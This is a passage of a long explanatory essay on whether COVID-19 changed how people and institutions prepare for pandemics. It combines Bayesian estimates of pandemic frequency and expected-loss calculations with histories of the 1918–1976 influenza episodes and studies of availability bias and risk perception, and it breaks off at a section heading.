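# Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19: whether a salient catastrophe changes how people and institutions handle risk

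## What updating on a pandemic would mean, and how much one pandemic should change

Pandemic preparedness covers the measures that governments, companies and households take before an outbreak to make it less likely or less harmful. These include surveillance for new diseases, stockpiles of masks and drugs, spare capacity for making vaccines, written plans and household supplies. Treating patients and closing schools once a disease is spreading count as response, though a good response usually depends on preparations made years earlier.

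COVID-19 was the hardest test of such measures in a century. When the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the emergency in May 2023, the official count stood at about seven million deaths, but the real toll was several times higher. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024), the report of a Lancet commission on health investment, put excess deaths (those beyond the number expected without the pandemic) at just over 26 million. Even so, in May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group that tracks readiness, concluded in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* that the world is no safer from pandemics. In the United States, states and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026).

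The obvious reading is that people forgot, or never learned. Whether that is right depends on what learning would have looked like.

### Belief, willingness to pay and action

Salience is how strongly an event or risk draws attention at a given moment. An ongoing pandemic is far more salient than one that might start in 2041. Salience can affect judgement through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists have studied in experiments since 1973. Updating means changing a belief in light of new evidence, and it doesn't have to depend on how much attention someone pays. Someone could think about COVID-19 every day of 2020 without learning anything about how often pandemics happen, while an epidemiologist who revised their estimate of that frequency could keep the new estimate long after they stopped thinking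 about COVID-19.

A belief about the risk is different from what a person says they would pay to reduce it (their stated willingness to pay), and both are different from what the person does. Surveys can measure beliefs and stated willingness to pay, but measuring action requires looking at purchases, votes and budgets. A household may correctly raise its estimate of the danger and still buy nothing, because money is short or because the most important protection, early detection of a new virus, is not something a household can buy. A voter may tell a pollster that preparedness deserves more money and then choose a candidate based on housing costs. Institutions have forecasts, laws, budget lines and staff rather than a single belief. A health ministry can keep filling a stockpile because a statute requires it, long after its officials have stopped worrying about pandemics, or let the stockpile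 expire despite warnings from its own experts.

Diplomacy offers an example of belief without much action. In the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft declaration for a summit that September, governments said they "remain concerned that the world is still insufficiently prepared". Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that the draft contained few practical plans. Talks on the last outstanding part of the WHO's Pandemic Agreement were also moving slowly.

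### How far one pandemic should move an estimate

Judging whether people updated too little or too much requires a figure for how much they should have updated. Bayesian statistics provides a way to calculate it. The method represents a belief as a starting estimate with a certain weight, and gives a rule for combining that estimate with new evidence.

Suppose that pandemics start at random, independently of one another, at some steady average rate per year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Nobody knows the rate, so the estimator keeps a whole spread of possible rates in play, some more plausible than others, and a convenient form for that spread is the Gamma distribution. Two numbers describe it, and both have an everyday reading. The shape, *a*, acts like a number of pandemics already seen. The other number, *b*, acts like a number of years already watched. When *t* further years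 bring *n* further pandemics, one simply adds them on, and the estimate of the yearly rate becomes

(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*).

With many years in the denominator, one more event hardly moves the fraction. With few, it moves a lot.

Suppose a planner at the end of 2019 knows the history. The usual list for 1900 to 2019 has four pandemics, all of them influenza: 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. *The early impact of the Covid-19 pandemic*, an economics paper from the spring of 2020, gives the same four. The planner starts with *a* = 0.5, a standard choice for someone who wants the estimate to rest almost wholly on the record, and with no prior years, so *b* = 0. A newcomer has ignored the history and starts with a vague sense that pandemics hardly ever happen, expressed as half an event in 50 years. Both then update on COVID-19.

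| Who is estimating | Before COVID-19 | After COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed planner | 4.5/120 = 3.75% a year | 5.5/121 = 4.5% a year |
| Newcomer | 0.5/50 = 1% a year | 1.5/51 = 2.9% a year |

The newcomer's estimate nearly triples and the planner's rises by about a fifth, though both applied the same rule correctly. Even after COVID-19, the newcomer's estimate is lower than the planner's was before it. So a large change of mind after a disaster may mostly reflect how little a person knew beforehand, and a small change is no sign of complacency in someone who started from the base rate (how often an event occurred over a long period before the latest case).

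Informed planners of this kind existed. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, an analysis that predates the 2009 pandemic, used a base case of one pandemic every 33 years, or a 3% chance each year, because there had been three in the previous century.

The list of four leaves out the 1977 influenza and HIV. The 1977 virus spread round the world, but it closely matched strains from around 1950, so most people over about 25 already had some immunity. Many researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It is left out because it is weak evidence of how often new viruses emerge from nature. HIV has killed more people than any influenza pandemic since 1918, but it is left out because it has spread over decades and never ended, unlike a sudden outbreak. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, also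 exclude HIV because it is still active, and Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, exclude it because it is endemic, meaning constantly present. Counting both the 1977 influenza and HIV gives 5.4% before COVID-19 and 6.2% after. Both figures are higher than with the list of four, but the increase is still about 0.8 percentage points, because one more event in 121 years adds roughly that much whatever the earlier count.

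The length of the record matters more. The rule assumes a steady rate, but the rate has probably varied. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly number of epidemics had varied ninefold since 1600, and Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that diseases are jumping from animals to people more often. If a planner therefore trusts only the years since 1950, COVID-19 raises the yearly estimate from 3.5/70, or 5%, to 4.5/71, or 6.3%.

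The calculations above count the mild pandemic of 2009 the same as that of 1918, which killed about 50 million people. If the planner counts only pandemics with a death toll on the scale of COVID-19's, 1918 is the only case before 2020, and the estimate rises from 1.5/120 (1.25%) to 2.5/121 (2.1%). That is the same small increase in percentage points as before, but it raises the estimate by about two thirds. The claim that an informed person should barely change their estimate therefore holds for pandemics in general, but less well for very severe ones, because there were so few earlier cases.

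All of these estimates are imprecise. The planner's 95% range was about 1.1% to 7.9% before COVID-19 and about 1.6% to 9.1% after it, so the shift is small compared with the uncertainty that already existed.

Quiet years pull the estimate down again, but slowly. If no new pandemic has begun by the end of 2026, the planner stands at 5.5/127, or 4.3%. Madhav and colleagues describe a pattern of "panic and neglect", in which money and attention surge during an outbreak and fall away after it. An informed estimate of frequency cannot produce that pattern by itself, since it neither leaps during the outbreak nor collapses afterwards. (Some fall in spending would be reasonable on other grounds. A full stockpile costs less to maintain than it did to buy.)

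### What else there was to learn

COVID-19 may have taught informed planners least about how often pandemics occur. It taught them more about the cost, because before 2020 nobody had seen what a severe pandemic, together with the shutdowns that people and governments choose in response, does to a modern economy. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) cites an International Monetary Fund projection of about $13.8 trillion in lost world output through 2024.

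Planners also had a great deal to learn about which measures work. Jamison and colleagues compared the 30 most populous countries by excess deaths as a percentage of the deaths otherwise expected. Japan did best at 3.8% and Russia worst at 26%. They credit much of the best performers' success to acting early, isolating the infected, quarantining their contacts and supporting people who had to stay at home. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these measures because the countries differ in many other ways. The death figures for the later years are also modelled estimates from *The Economist*. Still, a planner who in 2019 thought pandemic policy was almost entirely about vaccines had good reason to reconsider.

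Cullinan describes the PRIME Commission's review of 20 countries, which found that technical plans had left millions of people exposed. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number could not get vaccinated. Peru's emergency cash transfers did not cover domestic workers. Administrative gaps like these are hard to spot in a written plan but obvious once it is running.

A government that prepares carefully for a repeat of COVID-19 has learned too much from a single case, because it has chosen its scenario by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic). In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, influenza accounts for nearly twice as many expected deaths as new coronaviruses. The next pandemic may also kill mainly young adults, as the one in 1918 did.

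Failing to prepare is therefore not proof of failing to update, which has to be shown with evidence about people's beliefs. A finance ministry may have had the right estimate for twenty years and still not spend, because most of the benefit would go to others. Jamison and colleagues make this point about countries with small populations, whose finance ministries may reasonably see little gain in paying for surveillance that mostly protects people abroad. Another government may have concluded from COVID-19, rightly or wrongly, that its agencies would waste the money. Nor does a new stockpile prove that anyone updated, since it may result from lobbying, a court ruling or a brief public scare.

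### What preparation could be worth

A decision not to prepare can still be a bad one. The expected yearly loss, which is the yearly probability of a pandemic multiplied by the loss it would cause, gives a rough idea of how bad.

To estimate how likely large epidemics are, Marani and colleagues assembled a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with usable death counts, they calculated intensity, measured as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The distribution of intensities has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises. Combining that distribution with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019, they found that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once every 59 years on average, or with a 1.7% chance each year. The more familiar "two per cent", as in Duke-NUS's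 *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, is this figure rounded up. Because the data don't include COVID-19, somebody could in principle have calculated the risk of an event of that size in 2019.

The cost comes from two Harvard economists, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated the total for the United States alone, on the assumption that the country would largely contain the disease by the autumn of 2021. Cutler and Summers's appendix sets out the four parts:

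- Lost output, $7.6 trillion: the gap between official projections of gross domestic product for 2020 to 2030 made before the pandemic and in July 2020.
- Early deaths, $4.4 trillion: 625,000 deaths at $7 million each.
- Lasting illness, $2.6 trillion: a third of 3.2 million survivors of severe disease, each losing 35% of their quality of life.
- Anxiety and depression, $1.6 trillion: 79 million more adults with symptoms for one year, at $20,000 each.

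If a pandemic that would cost the United States $16 trillion has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $320 billion a year. A programme that cut that loss by a tenth would be worth $32 billion a year, before subtracting its cost.

This result depends a good deal on the probability. At an unrounded 1.7%, the expected loss is about $270 billion. Marani and colleagues also reason that without lockdowns and contact tracing COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people, and that an epidemic of that intensity should come only once every 209 years, or 0.5% a year. At 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $77 billion and the value of the programme to under $8 billion. Those figures are probably too low, because they combine the probability of a far deadlier epidemic with the cost of the milder one that happened. But the 59-year interval is based on reported deaths,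 which were well below the true number, and a fuller count would put it somewhere between 59 and 209 years. Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and put the annual probability of a death toll like that of COVID-19 at 2–3%, which would mean an expected loss of $320 billion to $480 billion. Two per cent looks like a fair middle value.

The $16 trillion estimate is too low in some respects and too high in others. By the end of 2021 the United States had suffered 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people, according to the figures in Madhav and colleagues, which is more than 900,000 deaths rather than the 625,000 assumed. American output, however, recovered faster than the projections of July 2020 implied. The total also depends on a judgement about the value of a life, and at $10 million per life it would pass $19 trillion. The calculation uses the same $16 trillion for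 every pandemic at or above the threshold, including those far worse than COVID-19. In the simulations, the 1.4% of events that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths, so using a single figure leaves out much of the danger.

The weakest number is the assumed one-tenth reduction in loss, which is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much a given programme would reduce the loss from a future pandemic. The sevenfold gap between Japan and Russia suggests that a much larger reduction is possible, but some of that gap surely comes from things a preparedness budget cannot buy, such as public trust. The $88.2 billion plan that the White House put to Congress in 2022 works out at about $18 billion a year over five years. At a 2% yearly risk, spending at that rate pays for itself if it cuts the expected loss by between 5% and 6%. Hutubessy and colleagues argue that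 investing is worthwhile even if serious pandemics come only once or twice a century. At once a century, the same spending would need to cut the loss by 11% to pay for itself.

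## 1918 to 1976: what followed the influenza pandemics

The 1918 influenza pandemic should have been a strong lesson in preparedness. *Epidemics and trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, 2021) gives a toll of at least 50 million people and possibly 100 million. The range is wide because many countries recorded deaths poorly. The United States had about 546,000 excess deaths, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, and young, healthy adults died in unusually high numbers.

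### 1918: little commemoration, slow construction

The American historian Alfred Crosby argued that his country then forgot the 1918 pandemic. His book was published in 1976 as *Epidemic and Peace, 1918* and reissued in 1989 as *America's Forgotten Pandemic*. Much of his evidence was how little had been written about the pandemic. History textbooks hardly mentioned it, and in the main index to American magazine articles for 1919 to 1921, baseball took up more space than influenza. Crosby gave several reasons: the war drew attention away from the disease, it came and went within months, most people who caught it recovered, and Americans of the time were used to losing relatives to infections.

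Even doctors kept quiet about the pandemic. Victor Vaughan, a physician who had feared for the survival of civilisation at the height of the outbreak, wrote in his memoirs less than ten years later, "I am not going into the history of the influenza epidemic." Inverse's *Covid-19* reprints the passage.

Later historians have disputed the word "forgotten". Jones (2018) notes in *What is Forgotten?* that at least two decades of research have complicated the story. The fullest reply is *Pandemic Re-Awakenings* (2021), a collection edited by the historian Guy Beiner, which traces family and cultural memories that never became part of the official past. Scientific American reported in an article on Beiner's work that Americans have monuments and federal holidays for the dead of the world wars and almost nothing for the dead of 1918, yet many people know of an ancestor who died of the flu. The disagreement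 is narrower than the titles suggest, since Crosby also thought that the pandemic had deeply affected individuals, though it had hardly changed institutions. Private memory does not itself produce funding, but it can last long enough to influence someone who controls a budget, as it did in 1976.

Meanwhile, specialists developed disease surveillance and vaccines. From the 1920s the League of Nations' health organisation collected and published reports of epidemics from many countries, though typhus in eastern Europe prompted this work as much as influenza did. In the 1940s the United States Army, which had lost thousands of recruits to influenza in 1918, sponsored the first widely used influenza vaccine. The World Influenza Centre in London and a network of laboratories to track the virus followed late in that decade. Fiocruz's *The Forgotten and Unforgotten 'Spanish' Flu of 1918-1919* says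 the pandemic played a decisive part in the World Health Organization's influenza programme.

Neglect explains only part of the thirty-year delay in setting up a surveillance network. Scientists did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933, so in 1920 a government that wanted to prepare for the next pandemic had very little it could buy.

The pandemic may also have left an experience effect, a lasting change in behaviour caused by living through an event. Aassve and colleagues looked for one in the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether most people can be trusted. They studied respondents descended from immigrants from 18 countries, using each person's year of birth and the number of generations since the family arrived to infer whether the ancestors had left before or after 1918. They assumed that families pass on some of the trust they brought with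 them. If the pandemic damaged trust, descendants of people who left a hard-hit country after 1918 should be less trusting than descendants of those who left it earlier, and the gap should be smaller for less affected countries.

Each additional influenza death per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of descendants who trusted others. In countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, the fall was 2.2 points, perhaps because newspapers there were free to report how bad the pandemic was. Trust in medicine also fell, but trust in the federal government did not change detectably.

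The result held up under many checks, including one for whether trust was already diverging before the pandemic, but the final comparison rests on 18 countries observed twice, with migration dates that are guesses. The United States also sharply restricted immigration in the early 1920s, which changed who could come. Aassve and colleagues controlled for the size of migration flows, but that does not fully account for this change. If the effect is real, it makes preparedness harder, because people who distrust strangers and doctors are harder to vaccinate.

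### 1957 and 1968: real pandemics, small consequences

The next two pandemics were much milder. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives 1.5 to 2 million deaths worldwide for 1957–58, including 70,000 in the United States, and one million for 1968–69, including 34,000 in the United States. But Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile*, found 12 excess deaths per 10,000 people in Chile, about three times the American rate, and rates differed tenfold between provinces.

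Unlike in 1918, the United States could now make a vaccine, but it did so too late both times. In 1957 a black market developed for the scarce doses. In 1960 the Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, set out a framework for the next pandemic that covered surveillance, vaccine production and research. Vaccine production had gone badly enough in the two pandemics that federal officials began holding workshops in 1971 on how to do better. *Pandemic Influenza Planning* nonetheless describes American planning up to 1976 as reactive, with officials making plans mainly when a new virus appeared.

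Switzerland is a small example of interest in influenza rising and then fading. After staff absences in the 1969 wave, the national railway and postal services offered their employees vaccination in 1970. This worked well enough that the government extended the offer to all federal employees the next year. By the second half of 1972, fewer employees wanted the vaccine, according to *Reconstruction of the Discourse on Influenza During Pandemics Between 1889 and 1980*. The medical journal that the review examined published only 12 papers on influenza between 1968 and 1974, half of them in 1970.

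Historians also neglected both pandemics until COVID-19 prompted new work such as Honigsbaum's *Revisiting the 1957 and 1968 influenza pandemics* (2020). The usual explanations for the pandemics' small effect on policy are that most of the dead were old or already ill, that schools and businesses largely stayed open, and that the disease seemed like a bad version of ordinary flu. The 1968 pandemic also had no clear end to mark and no obvious point at which to hold an inquiry, because descendants of the virus still cause seasonal influenza.

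### 1976: a pandemic that never came

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine influenza in four of the men, including him. The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Neustadt and Fineberg, two Harvard professors whom the next health secretary asked to find out what had gone wrong.

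Virologists believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that this virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the man who then directed the federal infectious disease institute, puts the number at about 200, nearly all mild cases. Yet by early March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

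Many experts also thought that a pandemic was due. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading influenza specialists, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates are too few to establish a regular cycle. Three accepted pandemics in the 76 years from 1900 to 1975 gave a base rate of about 3.9% a year, however long it had been since the last one. The next pandemic from a new strain came in 2009.

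When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, nobody put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had thought it was between 2% and 20%. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked at the meeting what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but got no answer.

Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that described a pandemic as a "strong possibility" and recommended buying vaccine for the entire population, at a cost of $134 million. He asked for a decision within two weeks. Manufacturers needed to know that soon whether to make the vaccine, because they grew it in fertilised eggs and had to secure the supply. The decision to vaccinate people could have waited, but Sencer combined the two.

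As the proposal moved up through the government, memories of the 1918 pandemic came to dominate discussion of it. When an official described the threat at health secretary David Mathews's daily staff meeting, people began telling stories about 1918. The assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, had grown up hearing his father's accounts of that year. Mathews heard about Crosby's new book, ordered copies for colleagues and gave one to President Gerald Ford. On 15 March, Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans. Five days earlier, estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%, and it was thought that one could be mild or severe. Mathews was now treating a repeat of the worst pandemic on record as certain, although there was no new evidence about the virus.

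Sencer later gave a different account of where the comparison came from. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar maintain that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and that the secretary's staff brought it back. The memorandum doesn't support this very well, since the second fact it lists is that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19.

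Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly. On 24 March he gathered a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on mass vaccination. All of them raised their hands in favor. Ford went straight to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". One of those present later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was clearer.

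The programme then ran into one problem after another:

- In June, trials showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or made many of them feverish. Sabin changed his mind and called for stockpiling.
- The same month, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who in turn refused to bottle the vaccine.
- In early August a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The CDC soon ruled out influenza, but the scare had revived a stalled bill making the government liable for injuries, and Ford signed it on 12 August.
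- Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme for a few days, although the deaths turned out to be a coincidence.

In a Gallup poll at the end of August, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to be vaccinated. By mid-December just over 40 million people had been vaccinated, somewhat more than a quarter of adults. That was twice as many as in any earlier influenza season, but only about half the share who had said they intended to be. Some of the rest would no doubt have been vaccinated later had the programme continued. Coverage also depended heavily on local organisation. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10%.

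In late November doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among recently vaccinated people. More reports came from Alabama and New Jersey. Early analysis suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk about elevenfold, to roughly one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per two million. Those risks would be small during a pandemic, but apart from a single case in Missouri, nobody had found swine influenza in a person without contact with pigs since Fort Dix. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

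### Whether the decision was wrong

The programme's failure does not show that starting it was a mistake, because officials had to decide before they knew whether the virus would return. Sencer and Millar defend the decision on those grounds, arguing that when lives are at stake officials should "err on the side of overreaction". Neustadt and Fineberg also thought it sensible to make the vaccine, but they objected to the commitment, made in March, to give it to everyone whether or not the virus reappeared.

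A rough calculation shows how likely a pandemic had to be for immediate vaccination to save more lives than waiting. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, as in 1957, and that vaccinating 200 million people beforehand would have halved the toll. Suppose also that waiting for a second outbreak would have lost half of that benefit, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and the states needed time to reach everyone. At one death per two million, the vaccine would have killed about 100 people. On those assumptions, the chance of a pandemic had to be above about 0.6%. Even the 2% that some advisers estimated in March was well above that.

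By October, vaccinating at once might no longer have been the better choice. The virus had not appeared during the southern hemisphere's winter, when influenza spreads most easily there. If a virus capable of causing a pandemic had an 80% chance of appearing by then, a March estimate of a 2% pandemic risk should have fallen to 0.4%, which favours waiting. An estimate of 20% should have fallen only to about 5%, which still favours vaccinating at once. Sencer and Millar would object that the virus's absence over the summer is weaker evidence than this, because in 1918 influenza appeared at an army camp in the spring and did not break out widely until late summer. If the chance of the virus appearing by October was only 50%, the 2% estimate falls to 1%, and vaccinating at once is still the better choice.

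The calculation counts only deaths, so it omits about 1,900 expected cases of paralysis, the staff taken away from measles and polio work, and the damage to public confidence, all of which are reasons to wait. The assumed benefits are also guesses. On this evidence the March decision was defensible, and the case for starting injections in October depended on how likely a pandemic had initially seemed.

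That is why the refusal to state a probability did so much harm. In July Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford went ahead. Most specialists by then thought the danger was receding, but they had never given the president a probability that they could lower. It would have been nearly as useful to answer Alexander's question with a plan to make the vaccine, train the vaccinators, and begin vaccinating when a second outbreak of a given size was confirmed. The CDC's staff had rejected this, arguing that influenza could spread across the country in less than two months, while vaccination would take two or three. One state commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough in that state in a real emergency, and other sceptics said two months, but nobody tested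 any of these estimates.

### Who paid for it, and what lasted

Five days after the suspension, the *New York Times* ran an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco", and the name stuck. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from the CDC. Voters seem to have cared much less. The programme was barely an issue in the 1976 election, and Neustadt and Fineberg thought its effect on the general public was small, though they had little evidence either way. The officials and scientists involved did suffer for it, and some still became upset when they talked about it more than a year later. Their successors could see that acting on a false alarm might end a career.

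Officials also drew practical lessons. Califano opened vaccine meetings to the press and the public. When a new influenza spread from the Soviet Union in late 1977, he proposed vaccinating only people at high risk, with $15 million in the first year. As of March 1978 Congress had not approved the plan, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at it because it came from the people responsible for the swine flu program.

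Even so, the 1976 swine flu campaign improved preparedness more than its reputation suggests. The CDC had built a much better system for detecting vaccine side effects, which let it find the Guillain-Barré cases quickly. By the autumn of 1977, CDC staff and colleagues at other agencies had formed a working group on pandemic planning. *Pandemic Influenza Planning* treats 1976 as the point when the habit of waiting for a new virus began to change. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had not changed that habit, though together they killed about 100,000 Americans.

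## How vivid events shape judged risk: the experiments from 1973 on

In March 1976, American officials told one another stories about the 1918 influenza pandemic and came to see a possible pandemic as nearly certain. Three years earlier, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had offered an explanation for this kind of shift in *Availability*, which introduced the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

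### Availability

In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others heard 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average recalled 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. A second group judged whether the list contained more men or more women. Of those 99 people, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the very famous names.

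Tversky and Kahneman supported their claim about real dangers with an everyday observation, not an experiment. They thought many readers would have noticed a "temporary rise" in how likely an accident seemed after they passed an overturned car. By the same reasoning, people who have just lived through a pandemic would think another one more likely than they did before, for as long as the memories come easily. They would also expect the next pandemic to resemble the last. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

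The paper's best-known result is less well supported than the one about names. Of 152 people asked about five consonants, 105 thought that most of them appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, though all five are more common in third place. But only eight consonants are more common in third place, and the experimenters chose their five from those eight. Someone who had correctly noticed that most consonants are more common in first place would therefore also have answered wrongly. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, tested a wider range of letters in German. Their participants' estimates followed the true frequencies, though pulled towards the average, and showed little sign of availability.

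The names study leaves open whether people went by how easy recall felt or by how many names they recalled. Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve found it hard and rated themselves less assertive than those asked for six, despite having recalled more examples. So the feeling of ease seems to affect at least some judgments.

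### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested the idea on real dangers. They asked people in Oregon how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give one group a sense of scale, they said that traffic accidents killed 50,000. The table shows some of that group's estimates, averaged so that a few extreme guesses do not dominate. The last column compares each estimate with the group's typical estimate for a cause that common.

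| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths | Relative to causes equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Tuberculosis | 3,690 | 966 | 0.6 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 times |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 times |

Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the real figures. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones of similar frequency. They put homicide, the textbook example of an overestimated risk, at less than half its true toll, so they overestimated it only relative to other causes.

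Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. Over 184 days, the local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and no deaths from diabetes. Explaining the problem didn't help. In a follow-up, 29 people read about how publicity and memorable images distort such estimates, then tried to improve on earlier answers. On average, 53.8% of their new answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% for people who had read no explanation.

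On this account, two years of heavy news coverage should raise people's estimates of how common a disease is, whatever its true frequency, and a leaflet about availability bias will not lower them again.

But later work has cast doubt on the link to the news. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later replications, one German and one Swiss, that had also measured media coverage. In all three datasets the media over-reported dramatic deaths, but only the Americans in the 1978 study overestimated them. The pooled data favoured "no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes" by about seven to one. In every dataset, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. Three datasets are not many, and Pachur compared rankings, which can hide errors in the size of the estimates.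 Still, most of the studies that had measured judgments but not media coverage also showed no bias towards dramatic causes.

If personal circles matter this much, people should draw different lessons from the same pandemic. If America's excess deaths up to the end of 2021 (28 per 10,000 people) had been spread randomly, someone with 150 acquaintances would have had about a one in three chance of losing at least one. But the deaths were concentrated among old people and in particular places, so some circles lost several members and a majority probably lost none.

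### Dread, and the weaker response to large numbers

People judge risk by more than how often something kills. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe studies in which members of the public and risk experts rated the risk of thirty activities and technologies. The experts' ratings correlated closely with annual deaths (0.92), while the lay groups' ratings correlated only loosely (0.50 to 0.62). Ignorance of the death rates does not explain the gap. Students and members of the League of Women Voters thought that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but still rated it the riskiest because they were thinking about a possible disaster.

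In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reduced people's ratings of hazards to two main dimensions. The first, dread, covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The second, unknown risk, covers dangers that are new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood. The more people dread a hazard, the more they want the government to regulate it strictly.

A new virus early in 2020 would score high on both dimensions, which predicts strong public demand for action at the time. The prediction for later years is weaker, because a virus is no longer unknown once everybody has had it, and dread of COVID-19 may not carry over to a pandemic that hasn't started. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that Slovic's dimensions look powerful mainly because researchers averaged ratings across people. For individuals, the dimensions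 explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in perceived risk. The original expert group also had just 15 members.

Ten times the deaths produces much less than ten times the concern. Psychologists call this weakening response to each further death psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle that lights up a dark room makes no visible difference in a bright one. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Taken literally, this means that saving 9,000 people from the smaller group was worth as much as saving 100,000 from the larger one.

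"Numbing" may be the wrong word for this result, since people could simply have been judging what share of those at risk the institute would save. Olivola and Sagara (2009), in *Distributions of Observed Death Tolls Govern Sensitivity to Human Fatalities*, offer another explanation, that people judge a death toll by how it ranks among the tolls they remember. Because small disasters are far more common than large ones, an increase from 10 deaths to 1,000 passes many remembered tolls, while an increase from 100,000 to 101,000 passes almost none. In an experiment, changing the tolls that participants saw changed their choices, as this theory predicts.

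In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a few enormous pandemics account for most of the expected deaths, so most of the value of preparing lies in the range where people respond least to the numbers. If Olivola and Sagara are right, COVID-19 may also have weakened people's response to smaller outbreaks, because a toll of 5,000 now ranks low against the tolls they remember from 2020 and 2021.

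### How public talk amplifies a risk

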